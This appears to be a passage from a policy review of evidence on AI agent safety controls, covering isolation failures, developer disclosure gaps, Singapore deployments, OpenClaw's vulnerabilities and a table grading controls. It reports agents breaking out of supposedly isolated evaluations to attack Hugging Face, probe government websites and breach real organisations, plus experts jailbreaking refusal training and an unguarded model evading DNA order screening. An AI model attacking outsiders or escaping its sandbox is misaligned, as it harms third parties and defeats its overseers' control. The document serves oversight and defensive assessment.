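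At OpenAI, isolation failed more seriously. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring was also too slow. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

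Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company's models broke into three real organisations during evaluations that went back to April. The isolation that was supposed to protect outsiders had been misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, and the delay suggests that monitoring didn't compensate for the misconfiguration.

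These failures support two recommendations in IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw. The first is to test restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, since a written policy may not take effect if an underlying setting is wrong. Such a test might have revealed Anthropic's mistake. The second is to keep shutdown switches, network rules and logs on a separate system that the agent can't change.

Better models may put more strain on these controls. In simulations published in September, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. On 1 October, the institute described recent improvements to the security of its own evaluations and the work still to be done.

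### What companies disclose about their agents

Outsiders often can't find out which controls a commercial agent has. Staufer and colleagues searched public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and asked the developers for corrections. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as guardrails, isolation and test results, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

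| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way for users to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 |
| Documented sandbox or other isolation | 9 |
| Documented third-party safety testing | 3 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |

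Few developers publish tests of the whole agent, as opposed to its underlying model. Staufer and colleagues list ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the four agents with their own system cards, though elsewhere in the paper they give the number as two. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

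Business agents have the largest gap in safety information, with 66% missing, compared with 44% for chat agents. Companies that sell business agents tend to publish security and privacy certifications instead. These can show that a company manages its data carefully, but not whether its agent resists prompt injection or refuses dangerous requests.

HubSpot's business agents illustrate why disclosure matters for safety. HubSpot provides the platform, and its customers configure the agents, which use OpenAI's models. By default, the agents need approval to act, but those that start automatically in the background can work without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and customers can't inspect the model. Each party could reasonably believe that another had tested the combination of model, platform and configuration.

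Missing documentation doesn't prove that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Openness can also make a product look worse. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, but it is also one of the eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. Researchers may have studied it more closely than products with no published problems.

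The index also provides little information about the agents that matter most for CBRNE misuse, because it includes only publicly available, general-purpose products. This leaves out specialised scientific agents and agents that companies use internally. A research agent connected to biological design software could be missing for either reason.

### Deployments in Singapore

Singapore's framework includes unusually detailed accounts of real deployments. One is from GovTech, which also produced the ARC Framework. According to IMDA, GovTech introduced two agentic coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first it applied three limits:

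- Only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants.
- The assistants could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.
- Staff could use them only on systems that weren't critical and had lower levels of data access.

GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools, and had testers attack these safeguards. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies and plans to include outside contractors later. Some users found constant approval requests tiring, so GovTech let them run certain commands inside a sandbox without approval. It also simplified the system for connecting tools because the first version was too cumbersome.

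This is good evidence that a large organisation can give agents narrow permissions and still get useful work from them. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the account doesn't include the number of errors, blocked actions or incidents before or after each change.

The automation company Dayos reports more figures, but most are about efficiency. Its agent handles internal IT requests, which Dayos sorts by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. The agent resolves the safest 60%, such as password resets, on its own. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. The system cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated decisions every two weeks, so Dayos could presumably calculate an error rate, but the case study doesn't include one.

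The AI agent OpenClaw became popular before its controls were ready. It began as a hobby project and launched in November 2025 with few security controls. By default, it can open any file that the person who installed it can open. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities. More than 100 were rated high in severity, and more than ten were rated critical, which means that a remote attacker could easily take full control of the system without logging in.

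Attackers also targeted users through third-party "skills". A security company found 341 malicious ones in OpenClaw's public marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some contained software that steals data from Apple computers. These counts don't measure how many users were harmed. Known vulnerabilities also increase as more people look for them, and OpenClaw's developers have since fixed many.

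This record makes the benchmark results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 resisted more attacks in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own agent software. But their tests measured whether an agent carried out malicious instructions, and attackers can get in through many software flaws without tricking the model. A company that compared the two products only on that benchmark could choose the one with the more dangerous flaws.

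By default, OpenClaw stores its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears whenever it restarts. Unless users change this setting, they may lose the evidence they need to find out what went wrong, and some incidents will never be explained or reported.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Serious CBRNE attacks are so rare that several years without one reveal very little about safeguards. The invented numbers from the earlier safety case illustrate this. With 20 attempts a year, there would be 0.002 successful attacks a year without AI and 0.01 with an unguarded model. The chance of seeing no successful attack in four years would be:

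- Without AI: about 99%.
- With an unguarded model: about 96%.

Under the assumed numbers, an unguarded model makes a successful attack five times as likely, but four years without an attack are almost equally likely with or without safeguards. Without those assumptions, four years with no attacks rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years, which is far more than anyone would accept.

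Prevented harm is also hard to see. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer rarely learns whether the person was dangerous, curious or doing legitimate research. A blocked person might give up, try another model or find the information in a book. Only giving up clearly counts as harm prevented, and the developer usually can't tell which of the three happened.

Errors that harm users are much more common than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive misuse, so deployment records could provide far more evidence of how well controls work. A company that runs a payment agent could count wrong payments per 10,000 transactions, add a confirmation step and count again. If the rate fell from 20 to 5, the company would have good evidence that the step helped, provided that nothing else important had changed. The main obstacle is that companies rarely publish such figures.

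### Which controls have field evidence

This table combines the evidence above with the earlier results on user protection. "Mixed" means a control has worked in some real cases and failed in others.

| Control | Evidence from real use | Evidence from tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | ChatGPT gave warnings in Las Vegas and Florida, but they didn't stop the users | Experts got past it in every system tested | Field: mostly failures |
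| Classifiers for biology | Anthropic blocked a real grant application | One layered system took 40 times as long to jailbreak | Field: a few successes |
| Account bans and police reports | Anthropic banned users, but one returned; an arrest in Sydney | OpenAI caught all of its active testers | Field: mixed |
| Filtering of training data | None | Early results are promising, according to UK AISI | Test only |
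| Verified access for scientists | Programmes exist, but without published results on misuse | None | None |
| Screening of DNA orders | None involving AI agents | A model without safeguards evaded one commercial system | Test only |
| Isolation | Failed at OpenAI and Anthropic | GovTech tested its sandbox, but gave no figures | Field: mostly failures |
| Narrow permissions | GovTech's rollout, without incident figures | Few direct comparisons | Field: weak |
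| Monitoring of agents | Fast at UK AISI, slow at OpenAI | Some monitors detect most planted violations | Field: mixed |
| Human approval | Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts | People often approve dangerous actions | Field: weak |
| Backups | Jason Lemkin recovered his data after the Replit deletion | None | Field: one success |
| Crisis handling | None that measures users' safety | OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations | Test only |

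The entry for DNA screening comes from SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A version without safeguards reliably evaded one commercial screening system, although SecureBio considers the evasion method inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. Screening companies therefore depend partly on model refusals, which experts have repeatedly overcome.

In each of the isolation failures, the barrier was open, incomplete or wrongly configured, and nobody reports the many times a sandbox contains a mistake. The failures therefore don't show that isolation is ineffective. Experts got past refusal training, however, while it was working as its developers intended.

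Verified access has the least evidence of any control in the table, although developers increasingly rely on it to loosen restrictions for scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many applicants they reject, how often verified users trigger alarms, or whether any have misused their access. This information would be especially useful because Anthropic's five biological cases involved working scientists.
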